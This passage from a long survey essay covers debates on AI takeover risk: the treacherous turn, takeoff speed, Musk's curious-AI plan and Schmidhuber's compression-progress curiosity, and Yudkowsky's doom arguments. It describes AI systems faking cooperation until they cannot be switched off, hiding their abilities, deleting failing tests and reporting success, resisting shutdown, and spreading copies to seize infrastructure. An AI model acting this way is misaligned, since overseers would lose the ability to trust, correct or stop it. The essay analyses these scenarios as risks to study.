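4. **Good behavior while weak.** An AI whose goals conflict with its makers' goals has reason to cooperate as long as they can switch it off, and to stop cooperating once they cannot. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.

The argument's conclusion is that people get only one chance to give the first superintelligence the right goals, because they would discover a mistake only when it was too late to correct it.

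The orthogonality thesis generalizes what Yudkowsky had realized in 2002. Some philosophers object that a truly intelligent being would recognize what is right and act on it. Bostrom avoids this dispute by using "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could have plenty of that skill without any moral insight. But the thesis shows only that a superintelligence could have terrible goals. Bostrom's reason to expect them was that human values are complicated and nobody knows how to write them in code. Someone in a hurry to build a superintelligence would find it easier to give it a simple goal, and almost any simple goal pursued without limit leaves no room for people.

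Instrumental convergence is most convincing for a goal with no natural stopping point. Bostrom argued that even an AI that only had to make a million paperclips might keep using resources to check its count, because it could never be perfectly certain the count was correct. This argument works only if the AI tries to maximize its probability of success regardless of the resources it uses. Whether real AI systems would behave that way depends on how people build them.

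The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence don't depend on takeoff speed, but the argument for a decisive lead depends on it most of all. If going from human level to superintelligence took a week, a project six months ahead of its nearest rival would finish before the rival reached human level. If it took ten years, the rival would be nearly its equal throughout. An AI could fake good behavior at any speed, but in a slow takeoff it would have to keep up the pretense for longer, while people studied it with the help of other systems almost as capable.

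Several writers doubted that anyone could get so far ahead. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) collects some of their arguments. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued that an AI trying to improve itself into a world power would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, and would do better to specialize and sell its services. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, observed that growing knowledge forces people to specialize, so a small group cannot be ahead in every field. Sandberg's point is strong against a small group of people but weaker against an AI, because a company that can run thousands of copies of one system can make each a different specialist.

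The essay favors a gradual takeoff but warns that an AI takeover may not require an intelligence explosion. An AI with only human-level ability might gain control of the infrastructure people depend on if it could spread copies of itself across the internet. Yudkowsky's worry about AIs acting together leads to a similar conclusion. In either case, people could lose control even if no single system had a decisive lead, although they would probably have more warning.

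The book reached far more people than the small group that had followed the 2008 debate. According to a February 2015 update to the essay, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all begun to discuss AI risk, and almost every major news outlet had covered it.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued for gradual change in a post called *Takeoff Speeds*, without relying on Hanson's simulated brains. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it doubles in any one-year period, so that people could later tell who had been right.

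"Slow" is a misleading word here. An economy that doubles every 25 years grows by about 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown, and doubling in one year means 100 percent. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that AI could transform the world completely, but he argued that growth would become very fast before it became extremely fast.

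*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple calculation of where the line between slow and fast takeoff falls. It assumes that AI can fully replace human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do, because total output then goes from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI was producing almost nothing and total output was about one unit, so the economy has already doubled over those four years and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. The economy has barely grown before then, so the takeoff counts as fast. In this model, a takeoff is fast by Christiano's test if AI output grows by more than about threefold a year.

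Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* extended the long-run pattern of shrinking doubling times into the future, with a five-year doubling ending in 2040, a two-year doubling ending in 2042 and a one-year doubling ending in 2043. That would be a slow takeoff by his definition, even though only a few years separate the stages. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo searched the past for cases in which output doubled without an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. The three centuries after 1300 were one candidate, but they did not strictly qualify, because output had already doubled in the preceding era and then declined.

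Christiano had two main reasons to expect gradual change, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. First, almost every invention has slightly worse predecessors that are still useful. If a company can build an extraordinary machine this year, somebody could probably have built a fairly impressive one last year. Second, the same applies to self-improvement. Before any AI is great at improving AI, another will be mediocre at it and will already have sped up research. Research would therefore speed up in stages, with no single moment when the world becomes unrecognizable. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

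In a long exchange in late 2021, Yudkowsky replied that progress often looks smooth only in hindsight, after people have found the right thing to measure. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but going from 66 to 200 at the same rate transforms society.

Yudkowsky also thought that world output was the wrong place to look for a warning. Governments can delay useful products for years, so AI might become able to drive every car long before the law allowed it to, with little effect on the economic figures in the meantime. A dangerous AI, however, could act without legal approval. An AI that intended to seize power might also pretend to be weaker than it was, which would keep its abilities out of the figures. This is a strong objection to using output as an alarm, but it doesn't count against Christiano's expectation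 about the technology, since capabilities can rise gradually without showing up in output.

Yudkowsky doubted that the capabilities themselves would rise gradually. There was no slightly worse nuclear bomb just before the first one, and the Wright brothers did not succeed by making an existing airplane a little bigger. His favorite example was human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to language, mathematics and spaceships.

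Christiano answered that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for skill with technology, so chimpanzees could be a few simple changes away from much greater ability without any pressure to make those changes. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, and they will make easy improvements as soon as they can find them. Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability, but not that it had to be smooth. Alexander thought Christiano had shown that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight. This seems right, because competition for customers gives companies a reason to make such improvements.

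The remaining issue was the feedback loop. Yudkowsky imagined minds that ran a million times faster than people and could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He found it absurd to suppose that they would still need a year and a half to design the next generation of chips. Christiano did not dispute that such minds would be fast, but he expected the world to pass first through minds that doubled the speed of research, and then ones that multiplied it by ten. In 2021, neither of them could point to a measurement that would settle how long those intermediate stages would last.

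### Whether people could learn from mistakes

If Yudkowsky is right about speed, people have to solve alignment before they have an example of the kind of AI they are trying to align. He wrote in 2008 that testing could not guarantee that an AI had the right values, and that a single misstep could be fatal. One advantage of a sudden takeoff is that a careful first builder could act without persuading rivals or governments. In a gradual takeoff, researchers can test systems slightly below human level, see how they go wrong and try again, and governments have time to get involved. But no single group is in charge, so competing companies and countries may ignore the results.

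Of those who expected gradual change, Hanson drew the most relaxed conclusion from it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he argued that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better later and could spend the money on something else in the meantime. This fits poorly with his forecast. He had written that growth could go from barely noticeable to a millionfold expansion in five years, and that an economy of fast machine minds would push slow human committees and regulators aside. In a later restatement, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he said the transition would take roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months. People could learn a good deal in that decade, but only if they had begun working on the problem before the transition started.

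Even a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition may not give four years of obvious warning. In the example where AI output triples each year, the economy grows by only about a third over the first three years, then by half in the fourth. AI companies can train many generations of systems in four years, while governments often need that long to pass and implement one major law. So technical researchers would probably get far more chances to correct their mistakes than governments.

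More time helps only if the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. Bostrom described how experience with weak systems could mislead people. In his example, clumsy driverless cars crash and each smarter version crashes less, so people reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. This would be true until an AI became smart enough to benefit from deceiving them, and then the good safety record would make them less careful.

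Christiano's reasoning suggests that AIs that lie badly should appear before AIs that lie well, and that people would catch the bad liars. But an AI able to judge its own chances has a reason not to try anything until it expects to succeed, so its behavior could change suddenly even if its skill rose smoothly. Early AIs might still make clumsy attempts because they misjudged their chances, and those attempts would be valuable evidence. But if developers responded only by training the AI not to repeat the lies they had caught, they might end up with an AI that told only the lies they would miss.

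## The hope that a curious AI would preserve humanity, 1991 to 2026

If people get only one chance to give a superintelligence its goals, they might look for a simple goal that gives it a reason to keep them alive. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, proposes curiosity. He argues that a superintelligence trying to understand the universe would want to see what becomes of humanity. His proposal is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, because he is recommending which goal to give it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had been building curious machines since 1990, and he defined curiosity precisely enough to suggest how long an AI would stay interested in people.

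### A reward for learning

Programmers often train an AI system by rewarding it for results, such as winning a game or reaching a destination. But results can be rare. A robot searching a whole building for one door gets no guidance until it finds the door. Schmidhuber's solution was to also reward the system for learning.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes a system that keeps a record of everything it observes, and a model that looks for patterns so that it can store the record in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity is such a pattern. It takes only a few symbols to write down, and anyone who knows it can describe many falling apples without listing where each one was at every moment. Whenever the model improves, the system receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

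reward = bits the old model needs − bits the new model needs

Schmidhuber calls this compression progress. Both models have to store the same record, so the system gets no reward just for collecting more data. Suppose a record takes 1,000 bits to store at first, and the system improves its model three times.

| Model | Cost of storing the record | Reward for the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 bits | |
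| Second | 600 bits | 400 |
| Third | 550 bits | 50 |
| Fourth | 545 bits | 5 |

The rewards add up to 455 bits, the first cost minus the last. This is true of any record that stays the same, because the costs in between cancel out. The record in the example could therefore never yield more than 1,000 bits of reward in total. Unless the system expects a breakthrough, it should look for something else to study after the fourth model.

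Schmidhuber thinks human boredom works the same way. A song heard ten times in a row bores people because they have nothing left to learn from it. A song in a completely strange style also bores them, because it seems arbitrary. People prefer a song that is new enough to surprise them and familiar enough to learn quickly.

Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded the system for wrong predictions, on the assumption that a model with large errors would soon improve. This assumption fails for random noise, such as the flicker on an untuned television. No model can predict the flicker, so the errors stay large, and the system could keep earning rewards by watching it. In 1991 he began to reward improvement instead of error. He also gave the system a way to forecast how much its model would change, so that it could learn that watching noise would not improve the model.

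Experiments by Schmidhuber and his colleagues showed that curiosity rewards can help a system collect ordinary rewards faster. He acknowledged that curiosity might sometimes "kill the cat," but he set that possibility aside. His formula has no term for harm to whatever the system is studying. A designer could add a separate penalty for such harm, but then the penalty, not curiosity, would be protecting people.

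### Interest in life, then in space

In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, Schmidhuber predicted that many curious AIs would invent their own goals and quickly improve themselves. Some would remain fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it." Most would be more interested in space, which suits robots and offers far more resources, since Earth's biosphere receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. They would build self-copying factories in the asteroid belt, transform the solar system, and spread through the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. Their goals would partly conflict, and they would spend much of their effort competing and cooperating with one another.

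Schmidhuber doesn't expect humans to play a significant part in this future. People who copied their minds into computers would have to change beyond recognition to keep up. He thinks this is fine, because he sees human civilization as one step in the universe's progress toward greater complexity. The transition goes well by that standard, but many people would call it a disaster.

Schmidhuber's formula predicts the loss of interest. Humanity offers far more than 1,000 bits of data and keeps producing more, so the limit on a fixed record doesn't apply to it directly. But new data earn a reward only if the system can use them to improve its model. Suppose an AI understood people so well that one more year of human history took a million bits to store and no better model could shorten it. The AI would gain a million bits of new facts but no reward. Schmidhuber's system also loses interest in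 a subject when it could make the same progress with less effort elsewhere. To keep the AI interested, people would have to go on surprising it in ways it could learn from, and teach it more for its effort than anything else in the universe, including other AIs that kept redesigning themselves.

The same paper contains a better argument for preservation. The system tries to maximize all its future rewards, so a patient AI might keep people even when they bored it, in case they became interesting again. Keeping them would take few resources if they needed only a billionth of the sunlight. But detailed records, or a small number of people in a laboratory, might serve the purpose just as well. And the AIs would give up the most by sparing Earth at the beginning, before they had any mines, factories or power plants in space.

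Schmidhuber offers people no other safeguard once the AIs lose interest in them. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an interview by email, he wrote that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed." He argued that once someone publishes a practical recipe for a self-improving AI, users will give it many different goals, and the AIs whose goals help them multiply will become dominant. A curious AI that set aside land and sunlight for people would have to compete with AIs that used everything for growth.

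In the same interview, Schmidhuber said it was highly probable that at some point in the next few decades an AI would improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days. A reader replied that this is hard to reconcile with his forecast of many competing AIs, because an AI that improved that fast could gain the decisive lead Bostrom described. It would then have no competitors to punish it for being generous.

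### Musk's claim that people are more interesting than rocks

In July 2023, Musk proposed that xAI make an AI that was "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking," in remarks quoted in Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He argued that it would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not," just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming it with morality, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI trained to be good might flip and become the opposite. People call this the Waluigi effect, after the evil counterpart of the video-game character Luigi.

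Alexander thought there was little evidence for the Waluigi effect. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard to reject Nazism, and he had never seen this turn it into a Nazi. If the effect were real, it would also threaten Musk's plan, because a curious AI could flip into one that preferred dull moon rocks to interesting people.

Musk has kept to the idea. *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*, in The News International, describes a video that circulated in early 2026 in which he said that his "intuition suggests that maximally curious AI is the safest AI." He defended this view at length in February 2026 in *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the businessman John Collison. Musk argued that an AI has to exist and be curious to understand the universe, so an AI with that mission would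 want intelligence to spread and last. He said it would also want to know where humanity was going.

Patel objected that people are trying to understand the universe too, and they are not helping chimpanzees expand. Musk replied that people could exterminate all chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. This is a reason to hope for survival, but Musk was promising more. He said that if the future went well, it would resemble Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which powerful AIs look after a rich and free human society. Chimpanzees have nothing like this. They are endangered, and scientists curious about them have kept them in laboratories. The protected zones exist largely because some people cared about the animals for their own sake.

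Patel also asked why an AI would consider people the most interesting possible arrangement of their atoms. Musk answered that destroying humanity would make room for only a tiny number of extra robots, all alike, and would lose the information about how humanity might develop. This is his best argument, because it relies on how little an AI would give up by keeping people. But he compared people with more copies of the same robot, and Patel pointed out that an AI could build a million different kinds. By Schmidhuber's definition, a curious AI would study whatever taught it the most for its effort, so people could be more interesting than a rock and still not hold its attention.

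Musk acknowledged that these were "only probabilities" and that Grok, xAI's chatbot, might not follow its mission. He added that trying was better than not trying.

### Abundance without control

Musk expects people to lose control of AI. In the February interview, he guessed that AI would exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years. He thought it would be foolish to assume that people could control machines with a million times more intelligence than all living things. By July, he thought people would no longer be in control in ten years, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). Unlike most optimists, who think things will go well because people will stay in charge, Musk thinks they may go well even without human control. Patel told him that this made him a doomer in a sense, and Musk said he was only trying to be realistic.

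Musk gave his best-known probability in October 2024, when he told a conference in Riyadh that AI would most likely be great but that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that it "goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2024). In the July 2026 interview with The Economist, he said that the risk was not zero. The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare's *Elon Musk, interviu* reports that he stood by the earlier estimate, while the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *Elon Musk* reports only that he did not withdraw it. Both describe the estimate as the chance that AI or robots destroy humanity, but "goes bad" could include much milder disasters.

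Musk's mood changed more than the odds he gave. In 2023 he said he would pause AI if he could. In July 2026 he said that he couldn't stop it even if he wanted to, and that people probably shouldn't press an off button if there were one, though he supported a slowdown that autumn. MyJoyOnline quotes him as saying that "the most likely outcome is incredible abundance for all." He expected robots to make money meaningless within ten years. The Economist's *Elon Musk’s vision of the future* reports that AI could take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, and that he had decided to "look on the bright side." The magazine remarked that this choice suits his business interests, since his companies make AI systems and robots.

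Besides relying on curiosity, he proposed that the leading AI companies, including Chinese ones, inspect one another's new models for a week or two before release and report any dangers to the US and Chinese governments. Inspections could catch some problems in today's models, but they would be much less useful against an AI that people could no longer stop.

Musk repeated his view of control, again comparing people to chimpanzees, in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson released on October 20, 2026. He said chimpanzees cannot give orders to people, and people usually leave them alone in the forest, so a superintelligence might have little interest in ruling us. 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, adds that he still hoped a curious AI would want to see humanity reach other planets. But he also said, "So I hope the AI is nice to us," in a clip that Semana's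 *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* reproduces. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* describes the remark as a joke.

The comparison with chimpanzees leaves out that people are designing AI, while chimpanzees had no part in designing people. People could try to give AI the goal of obeying them, and if they succeeded, its intelligence would make it better at carrying out their wishes. Musk could answer that nobody knows how to do this reliably. That may well be true, but he would then also have to explain how anyone could reliably make an AI curious.

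### What a curious AI might do to people

Alexander liked Musk's motives but thought the plan would be bad for people if it worked. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, "but this rarely ends well for the fruit flies." A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity happy and keep the other half miserable for comparison. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, they went back to other experiments, including measuring how long rats would struggle before they drowned.

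An AI could also study society without leaving it intact. Alexander suggests that it might dissect a few thousand people, learn the general principles, and then run simulations of people in contrived situations. If crude simulations taught it enough, it would have no reason to run detailed ones or to keep the original people. He adds that after a thousand years it might find intelligent lizards more interesting than people. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals, lose interest in the simulations too, and take Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

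The details are partly a joke, but the objection does not depend on them. Curiosity gives an AI a reason to learn about people, and many ways to learn about people hurt them. Musk's reply to Patel, that killing everyone would destroy information, is an argument against extinction but not against captivity, experiments or keeping only a small population alive. A wish to see how free people live would protect them better, because an AI can't observe a free society while holding its members captive. But the AI would have to be curious about that in particular, and stay curious.

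### Training exactly the right kind of curiosity

Alexander also thinks that nobody could build such an AI at present, because people cannot write a goal into it directly. They reward some behaviors and punish others, and many different goals lead to the same behavior during training. In his example, an AI earns rewards for acting curious, so it explores the jungles of Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. Its makers think it wants to discover things, but it actually wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system so that it can be completely certain where everything is. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and would stop people from having children because children would complicate what it is trying to understand.

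Alexander admits every company has this problem, but thinks Musk's goal makes it harder to solve. Customers want AI that follows orders, so companies can practice building it with today's models, but they have less opportunity to practice making AI curious. An obedient AI could help researchers with alignment, while a curious one might prefer to study insects. People could also tell an obedient AI to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began to dissect them, but they could not reverse the decision to make curiosity an AI's final goal.

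One of his examples doesn't fit Schmidhuber's definition. Alexander imagines an AI whose curiosity depends on how complex things are. Random noise is more complex than people, so the AI might replace people with noise. Schmidhuber's system doesn't reward complexity itself. Recording 1,000 coin flips takes 1,000 bits, and no pattern makes the record reliably shorter, so the reward is zero. A thousand zeros in a row also soon stop producing reward, because the system learns the pattern almost at once. Compression progress comes from data with patterns that the system has not found yet but can find.

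Schmidhuber's first attempt did have the flaw, however, and his second version removed it. Alexander also claims more broadly that most formal definitions of curiosity probably give an enormous reward to something people would find very boring. Compression progress seems to have this problem too. The digits of pi look random, but a short program can calculate all of them. A system that had stored a billion digits without recognizing them would need about 3.3 billion bits, and it would save nearly all of them when it discovered the program. Learning this single fact about a number would earn a reward about 7 million times larger than the total in the example with the table.

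After that, the system would get no more reward from pi, but a computer can produce endless other sequences that look random until someone finds the rule. If such puzzles offered more compression progress than people did, an AI with Schmidhuber's goal would have reason to cover Earth with computers that generated and solved them. A designer who foresaw this could change the formula, as Schmidhuber did in 1991. He could do so because his 1990 system could not resist correction.

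### Goals that mention people

By December 2026 Musk was also recommending other goals. He told Liel Leibovitz, in an interview for Tablet magazine, that he wanted to give AI the American values of freedom of thought, action and expression. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes him admitting that these values are "not worldwide," but that he likes them. In 2023 he had objected to programming morality because someone would have to choose whose morality to use, but now he was making that choice himself. According to a Chinese translation of the interview, 虎嗅's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he suggested that an AI could try to maximize the freedom of action of humanity as a whole.

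This goal protects people more directly than curiosity does. An AI that kept people in tanks or in a reserve would fail at its goal by reducing their freedom, even if it learned a great deal. But freedom of action is hard to measure, since one person's freedom often limits another's, and humanity's total freedom might rise while some people lost almost all of theirs. Alexander's point about training also applies, because an AI could learn to respect freedom in every test and still have a different goal.

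In the same interview, Musk also said that people could be a safeguard if the machines failed, because digital minds might prove fragile, while people have already shown that they can survive on Earth. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* describes this as a personal assessment. On this argument, a superintelligence would have a practical reason to keep some people alive, at least until it had made itself reliable or built better backups.

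In October he had asked people to write fewer stories in which AI turns against humanity and more in which it is helpful, perhaps as a friendly assistant or a gardener. Companies train AI systems on text from the internet, which is full of stories like *The Terminator*, and training on different stories might change how a model behaves. But the influence would be small at most, and the idea has the weakness Alexander described, since a model can learn to talk like a kind gardener without having a gardener's goals.

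### How xAI trains Grok

Musk's public account of how xAI trains Grok does not include a reward for curiosity. When the company released Grok 4 in July 2025, Fortune (2025) described three stages. Grok 2 predicted the next piece of text, much as a search engine completes a query. For Grok 3, xAI concentrated on pretraining, the large-scale training that comes before more specialized training. For Grok 4, it concentrated on reasoning.

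Learning to predict text is a form of compression, because a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. But Schmidhuber distinguishes compression from curiosity. A curious system chooses what to observe next based on what it expects to learn, while a model in pretraining analyzes whatever its makers give it. Other companies pretrain their models the same way, so pretraining does not make Grok more curious than its rivals.

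In the February interview, Musk said the next stage would be "RL against reality." RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. A system would design a technology or an experiment, and physics would show whether it worked. The reward is for results, so a rocket engine that flies earns it whether or not the system learned anything by designing it. Such training should make an AI very good at engineering, but Musk's argument depends on an AI that cares about discovering things, including things about people.

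Patel pointed out that it might not make the AI honest. A system can cheat, for example by deleting a test that its program would fail and then reporting success. A more capable system could cheat in ways that people don't understand. Musk replied that nobody can fool physics. Patel answered that an AI could still fool people about what it had done. He also observed that scientists who worked for the Nazis and the Soviet Union were rigorous about physics, and this did not make their governments any safer. Musk said that such scientists were often trapped in a system they did not believe in.

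Musk's more practical proposal for dealing with deception is for engineers to build "debuggers" that look inside an AI, find where its thinking went wrong, and trace the mistake to the stage of training that caused it. He praised Anthropic's work on this. If such tools worked, they would be useful whatever goal an AI was given, and they could show whether an AI that acted curious really was.

xAI might reward curiosity in some part of Grok's training that Musk did not mention in interviews, but other evidence about the company's safety work is not encouraging. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that xAI's former safety team had left. Musk responded that safety teams have no power and exist to reassure outsiders, and that safety was everyone's job at xAI. In July 2025, the month Grok 4 came out, Fortune reported that Grok had called itself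 "MechaHitler." That episode is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would want, but it shows that xAI could not yet reliably control what its chatbot said.

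## The prediction that everyone dies, 2022 to 2026

By 2022, Yudkowsky had concluded that nobody would learn to control AI in time. On April 1 he wrote on LessWrong, a forum he had founded, that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard," and that people should concentrate on dying with slightly more dignity. In June he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities," which gives 43 reasons to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability at most tasks, will kill everyone. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case in a book for the general public.

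### What Yudkowsky thought had failed

Yudkowsky counted his own institute, MIRI, among those that had failed to solve alignment. In June he described one of its attempts, a search for a mathematical description of an agent that would let people switch it off but would not try to get itself switched off. The researchers did not find one. He thought the problem was fundamental because of instrumental convergence.

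Yudkowsky expected other people's work to fail too. He saw no chance that Christiano's proposals would work before Google's DeepMind destroyed the world. He thought Chris Olah's research into what neural networks compute might at best enable someone at DeepMind to warn that a new model could be planning to deceive its makers. He imagined the managers asking what they could do, hearing that nobody knew, and carrying on because competitors were close behind. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later.

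Yudkowsky measured dignity in bits. A project earns one bit if it doubles humanity's odds of survival, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving.

| Chance of survival before the project | Chance after one bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |

Ten such projects would raise a 0.1 percent chance of survival to about 51 percent. Yudkowsky did not expect this, because he thought people would find only a few useful projects and further bad news would outweigh them. But giving up is undignified by this measure, since it lowers the odds. Planning around convenient assumptions is also undignified. A plan that relies on five independent assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of fitting the real world.

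Because of the date, readers wondered whether he meant it. A colleague at MIRI explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the pessimism was sincere, although the title was a joke. The colleague had asked MIRI's researchers about the risk a year earlier. Only five replied, with estimates from 66 to 98 percent, so even at MIRI some people were far from certain.

In the June list, which MIRI later republished in a revised edition, Yudkowsky said he would accept an AI that carried out some enormous engineering task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was possible, and wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, they would have to succeed quickly and on the first attempt. He guessed that two years after one company became able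 to destroy the world, five others would be too.

The first company to build a safe AI would therefore have to use it to stop everyone else, which Yudkowsky called a "pivotal act." To illustrate the power required, he gave the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he did not propose this as a plan. He thought an AI that could do this could also kill everyone, so he saw no way to save the world with a system too weak to be dangerous.

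Christiano replied within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that AI systems might well disempower humanity deliberately and permanently, and that the world could become unrecognizable within years or even months of AI first having a large impact. But he thought the search for a single decisive act led to unrealistic stories. A safe AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as speeding up alignment research and demonstrating the risk convincingly. He also argued that a company strong enough to destroy everyone's chips could dictate a new world order, and that governments would rightly treat it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary political agreement was unlikely, but gave it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gave to humanity surviving at all.

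### The five steps of the book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use less technical vocabulary and more parables.

1. Companies grow AI models through training. They do not design them, and they do not understand the result.
2. Training gives a model goals that only resemble the ones its makers intended.
3. The difference may be harmless in a weak model, but a powerful one will find ways of pursuing its goals that leave no room for people.
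4. A superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity.
5. People could not repair the first failure, because they would be dead.

Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty comes from their claim about goals. They write that a mature AI's preferences would be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own," however its makers trained it. If training had an even chance of producing acceptable goals, building a superintelligence would still be a terrible gamble, but the book's title would be false. The later steps of the argument assume that the goal is wrong and explain how that leads to extinction.

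### Growing a model and controlling it

Engineers train a modern AI model with a method called gradient descent instead of writing its behavior line by line. The method adjusts billions of numbers, known as parameters, until the model's output scores well. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, then shifts them all in the direction that improves it. Engineers can see every parameter in the finished model but can explain very few of them.

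The machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope drew nearly the opposite conclusion from this procedure in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control." Parents and teachers can influence a child only indirectly, through words, rewards and punishments, while gradient descent changes every connection in a network directly. According to Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent.

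Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, answered that having the parameters is very different from knowing what they do. He thought researchers would probably work that out eventually, but that the same knowledge would first show them how to make AI more capable. Pope replied in the comments that Soares, who admitted he had only skimmed the essay, had misread it, because the advantage comes from the training method and exists even if nobody understands the network.

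Pope is right about the method, since companies have taught models to follow instructions without being able to read their parameters. But gradient descent acts on what a model does with its training examples, and Soares is worried about what the model will do in situations that training never included. Belrose and Pope answered that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, the planning would take up circuitry that could be doing something useful, so training would tend to remove it.

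That should work against a plot that lowers the model's score, but it fails if the plot raises the score or barely lowers it. Christiano, who disagrees with Yudkowsky on much else, accepts that an AI with almost any motive would do well in training once it was capable enough, because a good score lets it keep its influence. Training would then not favor the honest model over the dishonest one.

### Whether training produces the wrong goals

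Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, but it did not make people want descendants above all else. It gave them desires that had usually led to descendants, such as a taste for sugar and fat and an interest in sex. Once people were clever enough, they invented ice cream and contraception, which nobody could have predicted by watching their ancestors. Soares similarly argues that the way squirrels reproduce today is no evidence that much smarter squirrels would not invent birth control.

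In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their review of the book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, reject the comparison between evolution and AI training. They argue that evolution can change only the genome, which contains far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent changes the network itself, so it is more like learning than like evolution. People raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too, so in this case, they write, you do get what you train for.

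The example is less reassuring than they suggest. Christian Europe condemned lending at interest for centuries and came to accept it as trade grew, so the lesson lasted only until circumstances changed. Children also have human instincts, and as *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* points out, parents don't have to specify everything they value, because their children already want similar things.

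Pope has argued against the evolution comparison for years. According to Oregon State University's profile of him, *The conscience of AI*, he won a $50,000 first prize from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2023 for an essay against the "sharp left turn," the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly spread to new fields while its good behavior does not. He told Soares that evolution produced its results through details that machine learning lacks, so we can't draw conclusions about one from the other.

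Christiano's view seems the most reasonable. He considers evolution a weak analogy for AI training and suggests animal breeding instead, because breeders choose the traits they want. If breeders had selected humans for friendliness and obedience, he thinks, people would quite likely be friendly and obedient across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the program carefully, it might not break down until ability was far beyond that range. The analogy allows for a disaster with a superintelligence without making one nearly certain.

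Belrose and Pope also argue that human values are easy to learn, so an AI should acquire them before it can destroy civilization. Soares objected that knowing what people want is different from caring about it. Pope answered that the essay was about caring, since a network tends to base its decisions on the features it can learn most easily, and human values are among those. But something close to human values may be just as easy to learn. If people press a thumbs-up button whenever they are happy with an answer, a model could come to aim at either their happiness or the button and get the same training score.

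Lauro Langosco and colleagues have seen this kind of mistake in a simple setting. They trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran to the right-hand end anyway, because it had learned the wrong goal, though not a bizarre one.

### From unpredictable goals to certain disaster

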